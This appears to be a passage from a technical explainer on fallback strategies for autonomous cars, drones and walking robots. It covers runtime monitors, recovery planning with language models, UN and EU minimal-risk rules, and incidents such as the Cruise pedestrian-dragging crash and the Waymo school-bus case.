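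A detector that doesn't classify objects might have helped in Tempe, where the Uber car's software kept changing the pedestrian's label. But it can only order a full stop, and it may do so even when the network has made no mistake. The newer design by Bansal and colleagues first sends the violated safety limit back to the learned planner to get a new plan. The car stops only if the new plan also fails.

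### Keeping options open while a language model thinks

A robot often shouldn't stop immediately just because a scene is unusual. A large language model may be able to distinguish dangerous anomalies from harmless ones, but it can take seconds to respond, and by then it may be too late for the robot to turn away. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, which is designed to account for this delay.

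AESOP works in two stages. The fast stage turns a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with embeddings from the robot's ordinary trips. If none is similar enough, it raises an alarm, and the robot sends the description to a language model for the second stage. The model selects either continuing the trip or one of several recovery options, such as landing in a nearby field.

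Meanwhile, a planner has to keep those options within reach. At each time step it plans one path to the goal and one to each recovery region, a place or condition in which the robot can stay safely. All the recovery paths have to use the same control commands for the first K steps, where K is the longest time the language model may take:

uⁱ = uʲ for the first K steps, for any two recovery options i and j

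A drone waiting for an answer might have a car park to its left and a field to its right. If it turns left, the field may soon be out of reach, and if it flies on at full speed, both may be. The shared commands have to work for both paths, so the drone usually slows down and descends between them. After each step, the planner shortens the shared part by one step, so the paths still separate when the answer is due.

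Sinha and colleagues proved that the robot then reaches the chosen region within T + 1 steps of the alarm, where T is the planner's horizon. The proof assumes that a suitable set of paths exists at the start, that the robot moves as its model predicts, and that the answer, right or wrong, arrives within K steps.

In a simulation of drone deliveries, AESOP allowed the language model 1.5 seconds to respond and planned 4 seconds ahead. It reached the region that the model had chosen in all 500 scenarios. A planner that kept a recovery path but did not account for the waiting time succeeded in 23%, and one that looked for a path only after the danger was apparent succeeded in 15%. AESOP's 100% follows from the proof when its conditions hold, so the comparison mainly shows how much the waiting time matters.

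On a real drone's onboard computer, detecting objects and comparing embeddings took about 50 milliseconds in total. The language models ran on remote servers. When reasoning step by step, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds. A drone moving at 2.5 metres a second would fly 47 metres while waiting for GPT-4. K has to cover the slowest answer rather than the average, and a lost radio link would mean no answer at all. Sinha and colleagues left open what the robot should do if no answer arrives in time.

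The real drone had to land on a red box. It went to a blue box instead when another drone was on the red one, and hovered in a holding zone when both boxes were occupied. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground also triggered the alarm, but the language model classified it as harmless and the drone landed as planned. These flights were demonstrations and do not give a failure rate.

The language model's judgement is the weaker part of AESOP. In written scenarios about an air taxi, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning detected 89% of the dangerous anomalies and wrongly classified 10% of the harmless ones as needing a recovery. AESOP would have let the aircraft carry on in the 11% of dangerous cases that GPT-4 missed.

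The models of 2024 are long out of date, but delay was still a problem in the *AutoAgent0* simulations two years later. Other work controls the model's choices more strictly. In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model proposes driving actions such as following the car ahead, and a program checks them until it finds one it can verify as safe. A fail-safe plan is ready in parallel, which can stop the car or, on a motorway, switch it to a cruise controller that engineers have proved correct. A poor suggestion from the language model can then make the trip slower or less comfortable, but it can't override the safety check.

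### A backup for a robot that can fall

A two-legged robot can't use braking as its backup, because it has to keep balancing even when it stands still. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford and Amazon, instead used a balancing controller on the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 powered joints. A learned monitor tracked the robot as it walked and switched to the balancing controller when a fall seemed likely.

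The monitor estimates the set R for that controller, which contains the states from which the controller can bring the robot back to a steady stand within three seconds. Nobody can calculate this set exactly for a robot whose state takes 69 numbers to describe, and a gripping foot and a slipping foot can look almost the same at the moment of contact. The researchers therefore trained a network on simulated recoveries and falls. A second program pushed the simulated robot into states that the training data did not cover but from which it might still recover, and the researchers added the outcomes to the data. The monitor hands over control if the network predicts trouble or if the state is too unfamiliar for a reliable prediction.

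They tested it on 4,096 simulated walks at each level of disturbance, with pushes to the robot's pelvis, torso or foot. With no pushes or only very short ones, the monitor never interrupted a normally walking robot. At the hardest level, where pushes lasted up to 0.3 seconds, the robot fell in 12.2% of walks without the monitor and 8.9% with it. The monitor prevented more falls when the researchers impaired the walking controller with sensor noise and dropouts. At the hardest level, falls then dropped from 47.8% to 20.8% of walks, but the monitor interrupted nearly 95% of them, so the robot would have got little work done.

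Simplex requires that the backup can recover from every state in R, and this monitor only estimates R. In a separate test with hard pushes, about 6% of the states it classed as recoverable were not. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they have not calibrated its predictions. They showed the monitor working on a real G1 but published no success rate for the hardware.

When balancing fails, the monitor can still give a warning. At the hardest level, its confident predictions of a fall came an average of 0.58 seconds before the torso hit the ground. Someone walking at 1.6 metres a second covers about 0.9 metres in that time, which may not be enough to get clear. But the robot might have time to bend its knees, turn away from a person or let go of what it is carrying. Feng and colleagues suggest using the warning for a fallback that limits the harm, but they did not build one.

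## Choosing the fallback: where to stop, and what to do when stopping is not possible

A backup controller can bring a robot to a standstill in time, but the designers still have to decide where the robot should stop. A driverless car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause the crash that stopping was meant to prevent. Drones and walking robots need other fallbacks because they fall if they switch off.

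### From slowing down to stopping in lane

The main fallbacks for a road vehicle, from least to most drastic, are:

1. Continue more slowly. The vehicle stays on its route at a speed that suits what it can still sense. This may be enough in light fog or during a short radio dropout.
2. Ask for help. The vehicle sends a question to a remote assistant, usually while it waits or creeps forward.
3. Finish the manoeuvre. A car halfway across a junction or a level crossing drives clear of it before doing anything else.
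4. Leave the road. The vehicle takes the next exit or turns into a car park, which can take minutes.
5. Stop on the shoulder, or at the kerb in a town.
6. Stop in lane. The vehicle brakes on its present course. This takes only seconds and asks least of the sensors and software, but the vehicle ends up standing in traffic.

A vehicle doesn't have to try these in order. If one of its two brake circuits fails, it may head straight for the shoulder.

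Finishing the manoeuvre often takes little time. Suppose a delivery robot moving at 4 miles an hour loses its link six metres into a ten-metre crossing. It needs 2.2 seconds to reach the far kerb and 3.4 to reverse to the near one. If it stops, it stays in the road until the link returns. Continuing is the best choice as long as its own sensors show the rest of the crossing is clear.

### A longer drive or a worse place to stop

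A vehicle that drives further can usually reach a better place to stop, but it spends more time moving with a fault. The total risk is roughly

risk = r_d t_d + r_s t_s

where t_d is the time the vehicle spends driving with the fault, r_d is the chance of a crash per second of that driving, t_s is the time it then stands still, and r_s is the chance per minute that another vehicle hits it there.

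Suppose a car on a motorway needs 5 seconds to stop in its lane, 15 to stop on the shoulder and 80 to reach the next exit, and that help arrives after 20 minutes. Suppose also that the chance of being hit is 1 in 10,000 per minute in the lane, a tenth of that on the shoulder, and practically zero off the motorway. The table shows the expected crashes per 10,000 such events for three faults of different severity. All of these rates are invented for illustration.

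| Crash risk per second of driving with the fault | Stop in lane | Stop on the shoulder | Take the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million (lost radio link) | 20 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 in 100,000 (one of two steering motors has failed) | 20.5 | 3.5 | 8 |
| 1 in 1,000 (the cameras are blinded) | 70 | 152 | 800 |

In the table, the exit is best for the mild fault, the shoulder for the middle one, and stopping in lane for the severe one, so a single fallback for every fault is a poor design. Nobody knows these rates precisely for a real car, so designers usually work out simple rules in advance instead of calculating the risk at the moment of failure.

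### Using only what still works

The most useful of these rules is that a robot should use only a fallback that does not need the failed component. For example, a car that has lost its radio link can't ask its remote assistants for help. The next table applies the rule to a self-driving road vehicle that uses its link only for remote assistance.

| Fallback | Radio link lost | Satellite position lost or doubtful | Unfamiliar scene |
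|---|---|---|---|
| Continue more slowly | Yes | For a short distance, or longer with map matching | Only if an independent check still finds obstacles |
| Ask for help | No | Yes, but the assistant may see the car in the wrong place on the map | Yes, if the car has detected the problem |
| Finish the manoeuvre | Yes | Yes, by dead reckoning | Only along a path that an independent check shows to be clear |
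| Leave the road | Yes, with a map stored on board | Only with another source of position | Rarely, because the drive is long |
| Stop on the shoulder | Yes | Yes, if cameras or lidar can find the road's edge | Only if an independent check shows the shoulder to be clear |
| Stop in lane | Yes | Yes, by following the lane markings | Yes, preferably along a stop path approved before the alarm |

The right-hand column has the most conditions because almost every fallback needs some perception. Even a stop in lane needs something to keep the car from drifting into the next lane. A stop that the planner prepared and checked in advance is valuable here because the car can carry it out without interpreting the new scene. However, the check is only as reliable as the perception it used, and the scene may have been unfamiliar for a while before the monitor raised its alarm.

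Some of a fallback's dependencies are easy to overlook. If the software finds road shoulders on a map, the car needs an accurate position to stop on one, even though a camera could have found the edge of the road. If a company requires a remote employee to approve every restart, a car that stops because it lost its radio link can't leave until the link is restored. Designers can find such cases by switching off one component at a time in a simulator and running each fallback from start to finish.

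The rule also assumes that the robot can identify what has failed. Two position estimates may disagree with no sign of which is wrong, and an anomaly score rarely identifies a cause. In such cases, the robot should treat every suspect component as failed and choose a fallback that relies only on the others, which usually means stopping sooner and in a worse place.

### Hovering, returning, landing and falling

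A small drone has five common fallbacks. The table assumes a multi-rotor drone whose motors and battery still work.

| Fallback | Radio link lost | Satellite position lost | Unfamiliar scene below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | Yes, while the battery lasts | Only if cameras or other sensors can measure drift | Yes |
| Return home | Yes | Only with another source of position | Yes, at a height clear of obstacles |
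| Land on the spot | Yes | Yes, but the wind may carry it sideways | Only if it can find clear ground |
| Open a parachute | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it can't choose where it lands |
| End the flight by cutting the motors | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the hardest impact |

Hovering gives a lost link time to return, and PX4 holds a drone in place for a while before taking more drastic action. To stay over one spot, a multi-rotor drone has to lean into the wind by the right amount, and it needs to know its position to do that.

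A drone that returns home usually climbs to a preset height, flies back in a straight line and lands. It must start while it has enough battery for the trip, which is harder to judge in wind. At an airspeed of 15 metres a second, a drone three kilometres from home needs 200 seconds to return in still air, but 600 seconds against a wind of 10 metres a second, because its ground speed drops to 5 metres a second. With five minutes of battery left, it would get only halfway home in that wind. The software therefore has to keep recalculating how much charge the return would need, and land or turn back early if the margin gets too small.

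Landing on the spot needs the least navigation, but the spot may be a road, a lake or a school playground, and without a position fix the drone drifts on the way down. At 1.5 metres a second it takes 40 seconds to descend from 60 metres, and a wind of 5 metres a second could carry it up to 200 metres in that time. The drone also needs a sensor that measures its distance from the ground, because a barometer only gives its height relative to the take-off point, which could be far above or below the landing place.

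A parachute is for when the drone can no longer fly, for example because a motor has failed. The drone cuts its motors first so that the propellers don't catch the lines. It then falls at a steady speed of

v = √(2mg / ρCA)

where m is the drone's mass, ρ the density of the air (about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre), C the drag coefficient and A the area of the canopy. With a mass of 10 kilograms, a coefficient of 0.8 and a canopy of 7.5 square metres, v is 5.2 metres a second. The drone hits the ground with about 136 joules of kinetic energy. If it fell freely from 50 metres, it would have up to 4,900. The parachute needs some height to open, however. If detecting the fault and filling the canopy take 1.5 seconds in total, the drone has already fallen 11 metres. Its trigger should also have its own battery, since a dead main battery is one of the reasons for needing it.

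Ending the flight means cutting the motors without a parachute, or setting the control surfaces of a fixed-wing aircraft so that it spirals down. Operators reserve this for cases where continuing to fly would be worse, such as when a drone is heading for an airport or a crowd. It is acceptable over an empty test range or the sea, and it needs only a reliable switch.

### When the link and the position fail together

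Many operators choose return-to-home as the response to a lost link. The drone can fly home without the link, but it normally needs satellite positioning to do so, and a jammer that blocks the link may block that too.

Assuming that a drone loses its radio link and its satellite position independently can understate the risk that a return home will fail. Suppose a drone loses its link on one flight in 100 and its satellite position on one flight in 1,000. If the failures were independent, the drone would lack a position for its return in only one link loss out of 1,000. But if jamming causes one link loss in ten, and the jammers also cover the satellite band, the return fails in at least 10% of the cases where the drone needs it.

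The climb at the start of an automatic return can expose the drone to more jamming. Going from 60 to 100 metres extends its line of sight to transmitters on the ground from about 28 kilometres to 36, which adds two-thirds to the area from which a jammer could reach it. The Lithuanian pilot who found good reception at 60 metres expected to lose satellites above 80, and a drone on an automatic return might well have climbed past that height.

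In ArduPilot, a multi-rotor drone set to return after losing its link lands instead if it has no usable GPS position. That follows the selection rule, but it works only if the drone detects that its position is bad, which it may not do under spoofing. If the false position is 500 metres east of the true one throughout the flight back, the drone will land 500 metres west of its home point and record a successful return. The Iranian claim about the captured American drone, though disputed, describes a real weakness, because an attacker who can cut the link can choose when a drone starts to rely on satellites.

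One remedy is for the drone to rely less on satellite positioning after losing its radio link. It can check each fix more strictly against its cameras and inertial unit, and reject sudden jumps. It can also retrace its route by visual odometry. At a drift of 1%, flying back 300 metres puts its position estimate off by about three metres, and by then it may have left the jammed area. Operators can also store landing sites along the route before take-off, so that a drone without satellite positioning has to navigate only a few hundred metres. If its cameras don't work either, because it is dark or the drone is over water, the only remaining option is usually to land on the spot.

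### Walking robots

A four-legged robot can fold its legs and rest on its belly, where it can't fall any further. A two-legged one has to get down in stages: it stops walking, bends its knees, then sits or kneels. Lowering a 35-kilogram humanoid's centre of mass from 0.7 to 0.4 metres above the floor reduces the energy of a possible fall from 240 joules to about 137. Both kinds of robot can get down without a radio link or satellites, but they need joint motors, power and a sense of which way is up. A humanoid that has lost one of these can at best fall away from people.

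### Finding somewhere to go

A stored landing site may be occupied, and a mapped shoulder may be full of parked lorries. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, which looks for places to stop while the robot is still working normally. FORTRESS starts from a short description, such as "empty flat roofs" for a drone or "vacant road shoulders" for a car, whereas AESOP, from an overlapping team, chose between recovery regions that people had defined in advance.

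Molmo, a vision-language model, receives a camera image and a prompt to point to such places. It returns points in the image, which the software combines with measured depth to get positions in space. On a real drone this took 5.8 seconds on average, too long for an emergency, so the robot does it periodically during the trip and stores the results.

The robot also has to know which places to avoid. Before or during the trip, a language model lists about ten general hazards, such as "near human" or "high temperature". As in AESOP, an embedding model converts these hazards, and descriptions of scenes the robot has handled safely, into embeddings. For each hazard φ the software then sets a threshold Δ_φ. A place x counts as unsafe if

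Δ_φ − d(x, φ) > 0

where d(x, φ) is the distance in meaning between the hazard and the objects detected near x. Suppose there are 100 safe descriptions and the designer accepts 5% false alarms among them. The threshold is then the largest distance that at least 95 of the 100 keep from the hazard, and a new scene is unsafe if it comes closer than that. In a test on a building site, a person and a ladder were each acceptable, but a person standing on a ladder came too close to "worker injury".

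When a monitor raises an alarm, the planner searches for a path to a stored place that avoids both obstacles and unsafe areas. If it finds none, it tries another place or another kind of place. On the real drone, checking for hazards took 0.011 seconds and planning took 1.28 seconds. A drone flying at 2.5 metres a second would travel about three metres in that time, compared with 47 metres while waiting for GPT-4 in the AESOP tests.

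Ganai and colleagues compared FORTRESS with two other methods in the CARLA simulator, where a drone had to land on roofs, some of them occupied by people, cars or fire engines. For a fair comparison, both other methods used FORTRESS's way of finding landing places and the same planner. One, based on AESOP, stayed two metres away from physical obstacles regardless of what they were, so some of its paths led close to a fire engine or a rooftop party. The other, based on Safe-Lang, stayed four metres away from every detected object and often found no path. FORTRESS planned a safe landing in more than 90% of cases, and failed when every roof had something dangerous on it.

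The accuracy of the hazard check depends heavily on the embedding model. On data from a four-legged robot at the building site, the check caught 82% of unsafe scenes and accepted 98% of safe ones with the best of three models, but caught only 51% and accepted 82% with another. Asking a reasoning model, o4-mini, directly about each scene caught every unsafe one, but it also rejected 30% of the safe ones and took 2.7 seconds on average. A robot developer would therefore have to compare models on data from the intended site before relying on one.

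The selection rule also applies to FORTRESS. In its hardware test, the drone avoided model buildings with a fire, construction work and parked cars, and landed on a roof garden. It got its position from motion-capture cameras in the room, so the test doesn't show what would happen outdoors without satellite positioning. The OpenAI embedding model runs on the company's servers, so after a link loss the drone could use only results it had already stored. The landing places come from a trained network, which can misread an unfamiliar roof. Ganai and colleagues leave moving hazards, wind and changing surfaces to future work.

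### Minimal and mitigated risk conditions

For cars on public roads, regulators also help decide what counts as an acceptable end to a fallback. Their vocabulary comes largely from J3016, a standard by the engineering society SAE International that defines the levels of driving automation. Its 2021 edition describes a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to this condition is called the minimal risk manoeuvre. At level 3, a person in the vehicle has to take over when the system prompts them, while a level 4 system has to reach the condition by itself. J3016 allows for anything from stopping in the current path to driving back to the depot, but because it is a set of definitions, it doesn't require manufacturers to prefer one option to another.

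On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules approved two texts on automated driving, Global Technical Regulation 26 and Regulation 185. They use the term "mitigated risk condition", which means that the risk is lower than before, but not necessarily as low as possible. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk and keep monitoring them on the road, according to UN News (2026).

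The June vote did not make either text binding everywhere. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries concerned six months to object to Regulation 185, which counts as adopted and enters into force unless more than a fifth of them object. The Global Technical Regulation works through national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026), each country that has joined the underlying agreement, including the United States, is expected to start putting all or part of the regulation into its own rules. A country that finds it can't do so must explain why in writing.

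In March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety case than on fixed tests with a pass mark, according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum. The same approach applies to fallbacks. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal for guidance on the new rules, explains that the rules set out when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how or where. It describes a vehicle at a full stop with its parking brake on and perhaps its hazard lights flashing. The vehicle could be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot.

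This freedom makes sense, because the best place to stop depends on the fault and the road, as the motorway example showed. It also lets two manufacturers respond to the same fault quite differently and both comply, if each can justify its choice. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April comment on the draft's reporting duties, pointed out that manufacturers would have to report a vehicle that failed to reach the condition when required, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place. The draft didn't define an unsafe place either. Negotiators amended the fallback requirements before the June vote, so the comment may not apply to the final text.

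Several basic points were still under discussion after the vote. A British paper of September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), treats both the definition of the condition and what a vehicle must do after reaching it as open questions. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group proposed that a car should fall back to a mitigated risk condition if the person who should take over isn't ready in time. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed stating that cars that don't count on anyone to take over must aim for a safe stopping place, just as other automated cars must. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) instead recommended leaving that explanation out until experts had looked at the differences properly. None of these proposals binds a manufacturer.

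The European Union has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), now in a consolidated version of 24 March 2026. The regulation uses the older terms, and its performance requirements include a section on the minimal risk manoeuvre and the minimal risk condition. The 2022 wording of that section was more specific about the stop than the UN texts are. It required the vehicle to stop in the safest possible place, considering the traffic and the road, and to aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² unless the failure was severe. The vehicle could move off again only after its own checks or an operator had confirmed that the cause of the stop was gone.

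The 2022 wording also allowed a remote operator to confirm a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposed, for example, but not to drive the vehicle. Under such a rule, a lost connection never leaves the vehicle without a driver, but it can prevent a stopped vehicle from setting off again if the manufacturer relies on the operator, rather than the vehicle's own checks, to confirm that it may move.

"Safest possible place" is also imprecise. A regulator can measure whether a vehicle braked at 4 m/s², but would have to judge afterwards which stopping places were possible, given what the vehicle could still sense and do.

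### Asking a person

Asking for help comes early in the list of fallbacks because it takes little effort and people are good at making sense of unfamiliar scenes. Gao and colleagues note that fewer interventions may save money, but withholding help a robot needs can make it less safe. The selection rule also requires a working link, but it does not account for whether the answer will be right.

In the Austin school bus case of 12 January 2026, for example, the Waymo car detected that it needed a second opinion and sent a remote assistant a question about the bus's signals. The fallback worked technically, because the question got through and an answer came back. But the answer was wrong, and the car passed the stopped bus.

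A car that simply accepts the answer throws away its own evidence. Suppose its software puts the chance that the bus is signalling at 90%, and assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After the answer "no", the chance that the bus is signalling is still

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 16%

That is far too high to drive past a bus that children may be leaving. If a second assistant judged independently and also answered "no", it would fall to about 0.4%. But two people looking at the same blurred video are likely to make the same mistake, so a second "no" would lower it by less than this.

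In most remote assistance, the car still avoids hitting anything its sensors detect, but that safeguard would not have helped much here. The lane beside a stopped school bus is often empty until a child runs into it, so a path through it passes a collision check. The car needed to follow the traffic rule about stopped school buses, and the remote assistant's answer had removed the reason to follow it.

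Under a stricter design, an answer that makes the car more careful could take effect at once, while one that makes it less careful would need support from the car's own sensors, such as several seconds of video in which the lights don't flash and the stop sign stays folded. A wrong "yes" would then cause a short wait behind a bus. Answers should also expire, like old driving commands. If an assistant takes ten seconds to reply, the bus driver may have switched on the lights by then.

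Such a design would make cars wait more often, which companies have reasons to avoid, since a car that waits for no visible reason also holds up traffic. But even rare mistakes add up in a large fleet. If assistants answer 1,000 questions a day from cars in situations where a wrong answer would be dangerous, and they are right 99.9% of the time, they will give about one dangerous answer a day.

Rule-makers have begun to consider remote help separately. Another British paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, from October 2026, divides it into remote termination, fleet management, assistance and driving. The paper suggests that future UN rules might cover what a vehicle must do when expected remote support doesn't arrive. NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on remote assistance. A rule about missing support would cover a lost link, but it would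 not have applied in Austin, where the support arrived but was wrong.

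## When one robot's stop causes harm

In the Austin school bus case, a car sent a request for help and received a wrong answer. On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco also sent a request for help, but it stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then drove off with a woman trapped underneath before anyone could reply.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise had hired, reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings, and Cruise (2024) published a redacted version of the analysis. At about 9:29 p.m., the empty car was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars started across the junction, and a woman walked onto the crossing on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked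 her way.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto the crossing |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.55 metres ahead of the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software orders it to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
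| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | Its software detects abnormal wheel movement and ends the manoeuvre |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The software had tracked the woman and the Nissan correctly, and the paths it predicted were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either would get in its own car's way, not whether they would hit each other. After the Nissan struck her, the software tracked her only intermittently. The car finally braked because it detected "occupied space" ahead, which it treated as a possible person.

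People disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Cruise wrote in a blog post that it "unavoidably struck her". Exponent wrote more cautiously that the collision may not have been avoidable. It calculated that a brake command at the moment she landed in the lane would only just have prevented contact, and that a human driver would probably have reacted too late. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and a slower car would have had more time to react.

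The car's response depended on which side of it had made contact, which the software determined from where it had last tracked an object. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to stop in the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but the map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software rejected the spot and the car drove on to find a better one.

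The car moved about 6 metres (20 feet) at up to 7.7 mph. One of its side cameras showed the woman's lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not recognise them as part of a person. Her body held the car back, making a wheel spin. The software treated the mismatch in wheel speeds as a fault in the car and stopped it. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The car came to rest with a rear wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries.

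### A fallback that inherits the fault

The car chose its fallback using the same object tracking that had just lost the woman. A fallback based on faulty perception can be wrong even if the car carries it out perfectly. Exponent found no sign of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so a monitor that checked for broken parts would have detected nothing until the wheel slipped.

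Staying put would have been safer because it did not require the car to know where the woman was. The car had already detected a collision, and its anti-lock brakes had responded when the front wheel ran over her. That evidence alone could have triggered a rule to stay still after any contact that might involve a person. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

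Koopman (2024) argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that the car should have waited for remote confirmation before moving. The wait would have been short, since remote staff in Arizona were watching and listening through the car's cameras and microphones within five seconds of the impact. By then, the car was already pulling over. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pull-over because the city had complained so often about robotaxis blocking lanes. The published investigation gives no reason beyond reaching a minimal risk condition, so this explanation is a guess.

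Cruise recalled 950 units of its driving system in 2023 (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*). It reported that the same problem could occur after a collision with any pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path, and that with the new software the car would have stayed where it was.

### How a stationary robot harms other people

In other places, a robot that stays still is the hazard, and the danger can begin while it is braking. Suppose a robot and the car behind it are both travelling at 15 metres a second, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². To avoid a crash, the driver needs a gap of 27 metres if the robot brakes at 8 m/s², but only 13 metres if it brakes at 4 m/s². Many drivers leave a gap of about one second, or 15 metres, which is enough for the gentler stop but not the harder one.

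Cruise recalled 1,194 cars in 2024 because their software could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind, according to the recall notice *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024). Braking shortens the distance to whoever is approaching, so the car's reaction could cause a crash.

A driver approaching a stopped robot car may not notice it in time. A crash at 15 metres a second releases nine times as much energy as it would if the robot had kept moving at 10 in the same direction, because the energy is proportional to the square of the difference in speed. Passengers must either stay in a car that may be hit or walk across moving traffic, and a wheelchair user may not be able to get out.

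A stopped robot can also delay help for someone else. In March 2026 a Waymo car stopped in the road near the scene of a mass shooting in Austin and blocked an ambulance crew until emergency workers steered it away. Three people died in the shooting and 14 went to hospital. The published accounts do not show that the delay changed anyone's outcome. San Francisco's emergency services had reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later raised the count to 74. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that none of these incidents definitively harmed anyone, though each risked delaying the crew and took up its attention. Smaller robots can also obstruct emergency crews, as when a delivery robot blocked a fire engine at a junction in Hollywood in September 2025.

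Rail vehicles can't steer around an obstacle. A tram travelling at 11 metres a second and braking at 1.2 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers while the driver reacts. San Francisco's transport agency complained in 2023 that robotaxis had repeatedly made unplanned stops that held up buses, light rail and streetcars. Designers can mark tracks on the map as no-stopping zones, but a robotaxi that no longer knows its position would have to recognise the rails with its cameras.

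Finally, a place can become dangerous after the robot has stopped there. Suppose a car stops in a dip with 10 centimetres of water, and the water rises by 2 centimetres a minute. After 20 minutes it is half a metre deep, enough to float many cars. The robot therefore has to keep monitoring its surroundings and may have to move again. But a car that may have hit someone should stay still until a person has checked, a rule that would have protected the woman in San Francisco. The robot therefore needs to record why it stopped. If the reason was heavy rain, it could move to higher ground on its own.

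### Eleven reports, but no rate

Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues collected cases like these in *When Stopping Fails* (June 2026) to find out why automated vehicles stop badly. Their table has eleven entries, dated from 2022 to 2026 and drawn from news reports, a presentation by San Francisco's transport agency, a legal filing by the city and a hearing in the California State Assembly. For each entry, they judged whether the weakness lay in perception, planning or control, or in two of these, and suggested an improvement.

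Control appears in seven entries, planning in six and perception in five. Tandon and colleagues conclude that the vehicles mainly lack ways to deal with people. They don't reliably recognise who has authority at a scene, follow spoken or gestured instructions, or detect when they have stopped in someone's way. Even a stop that goes as designed can cause problems. In one entry, several robotaxis pulled over as a precaution during severe weather in Austin, and some partly blocked traffic, including near a ramp.

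Some of the remedies in the paper already exist in part. One system it reviews recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds, but it was tested in controlled conditions with a limited set of gestures. Smoke, darkness or a police officer's improvised gestures could make recognition much harder.

Five of the entries come from the same Assembly hearing. Some entries summarise repeated events, and one covers about ten cars that stopped together. At least two describe cars driving through emergency scenes and away from police, rather than stops. In discussing the Cruise crash, Tandon and colleagues blame the sudden stop for the added harm, but Exponent's timeline shows that the dragging began when the car started moving again after stopping.

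Sorting incidents by cause is also uncertain without the vehicles' own data. A witness who sees a car block a fire engine can't tell whether the car failed to detect the siren or detected it but found no path out of the way.

The collection can show that these harms happen, but not how often, because its eleven entries could come from a thousand stops or from ten million. Tandon and colleagues don't describe how they searched for cases. They call the table a small sample and hoped it would be representative, but there is no way to check this. The news rarely covers stops that go well, or bad ones on an empty street at night.

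### Is stopping still the right default?

One reason to stop is that a stationary robot adds no energy to a crash. Another is that stopping gives remote staff time to see what has happened, and in the Cruise case a few more seconds would have been enough. Stopping is also easier to verify than driving on, because engineers would have to show that a moving robot can handle everything it might meet on the way, even though part of its system may be faulty.

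The objection is that a stop makes the robot and whoever is in front of it safer but may endanger others, such as drivers behind it or a patient waiting for an ambulance. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, writes that emergency workers in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" automated vehicles. He wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard, so that not every halt counts. He says a car that simply pauses in an active lane in a way a human driver would not should arguably count as level 3, which relies on a person to take over.

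These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the first is strongest where traffic is slow and the second where traffic is fast or the robot blocks the only way through. A delivery robot on a wide pavement should nearly always stop. Whether a car should stop on a motorway or a tram line depends on how often stopping there leads to harm, compared with driving a little further.

Figures published in 2025 and 2026 don't appear to settle that question. Waymo's claim about serious-injury crashes is per mile, so it combines ordinary driving with fallback stops. The San Francisco count of 74 incidents is a raw total rather than a rate. Testing either argument would require a company to publish how many unplanned stops its vehicles made in traffic, how long they lasted, and how many led to a crash or blocked an emergency vehicle.

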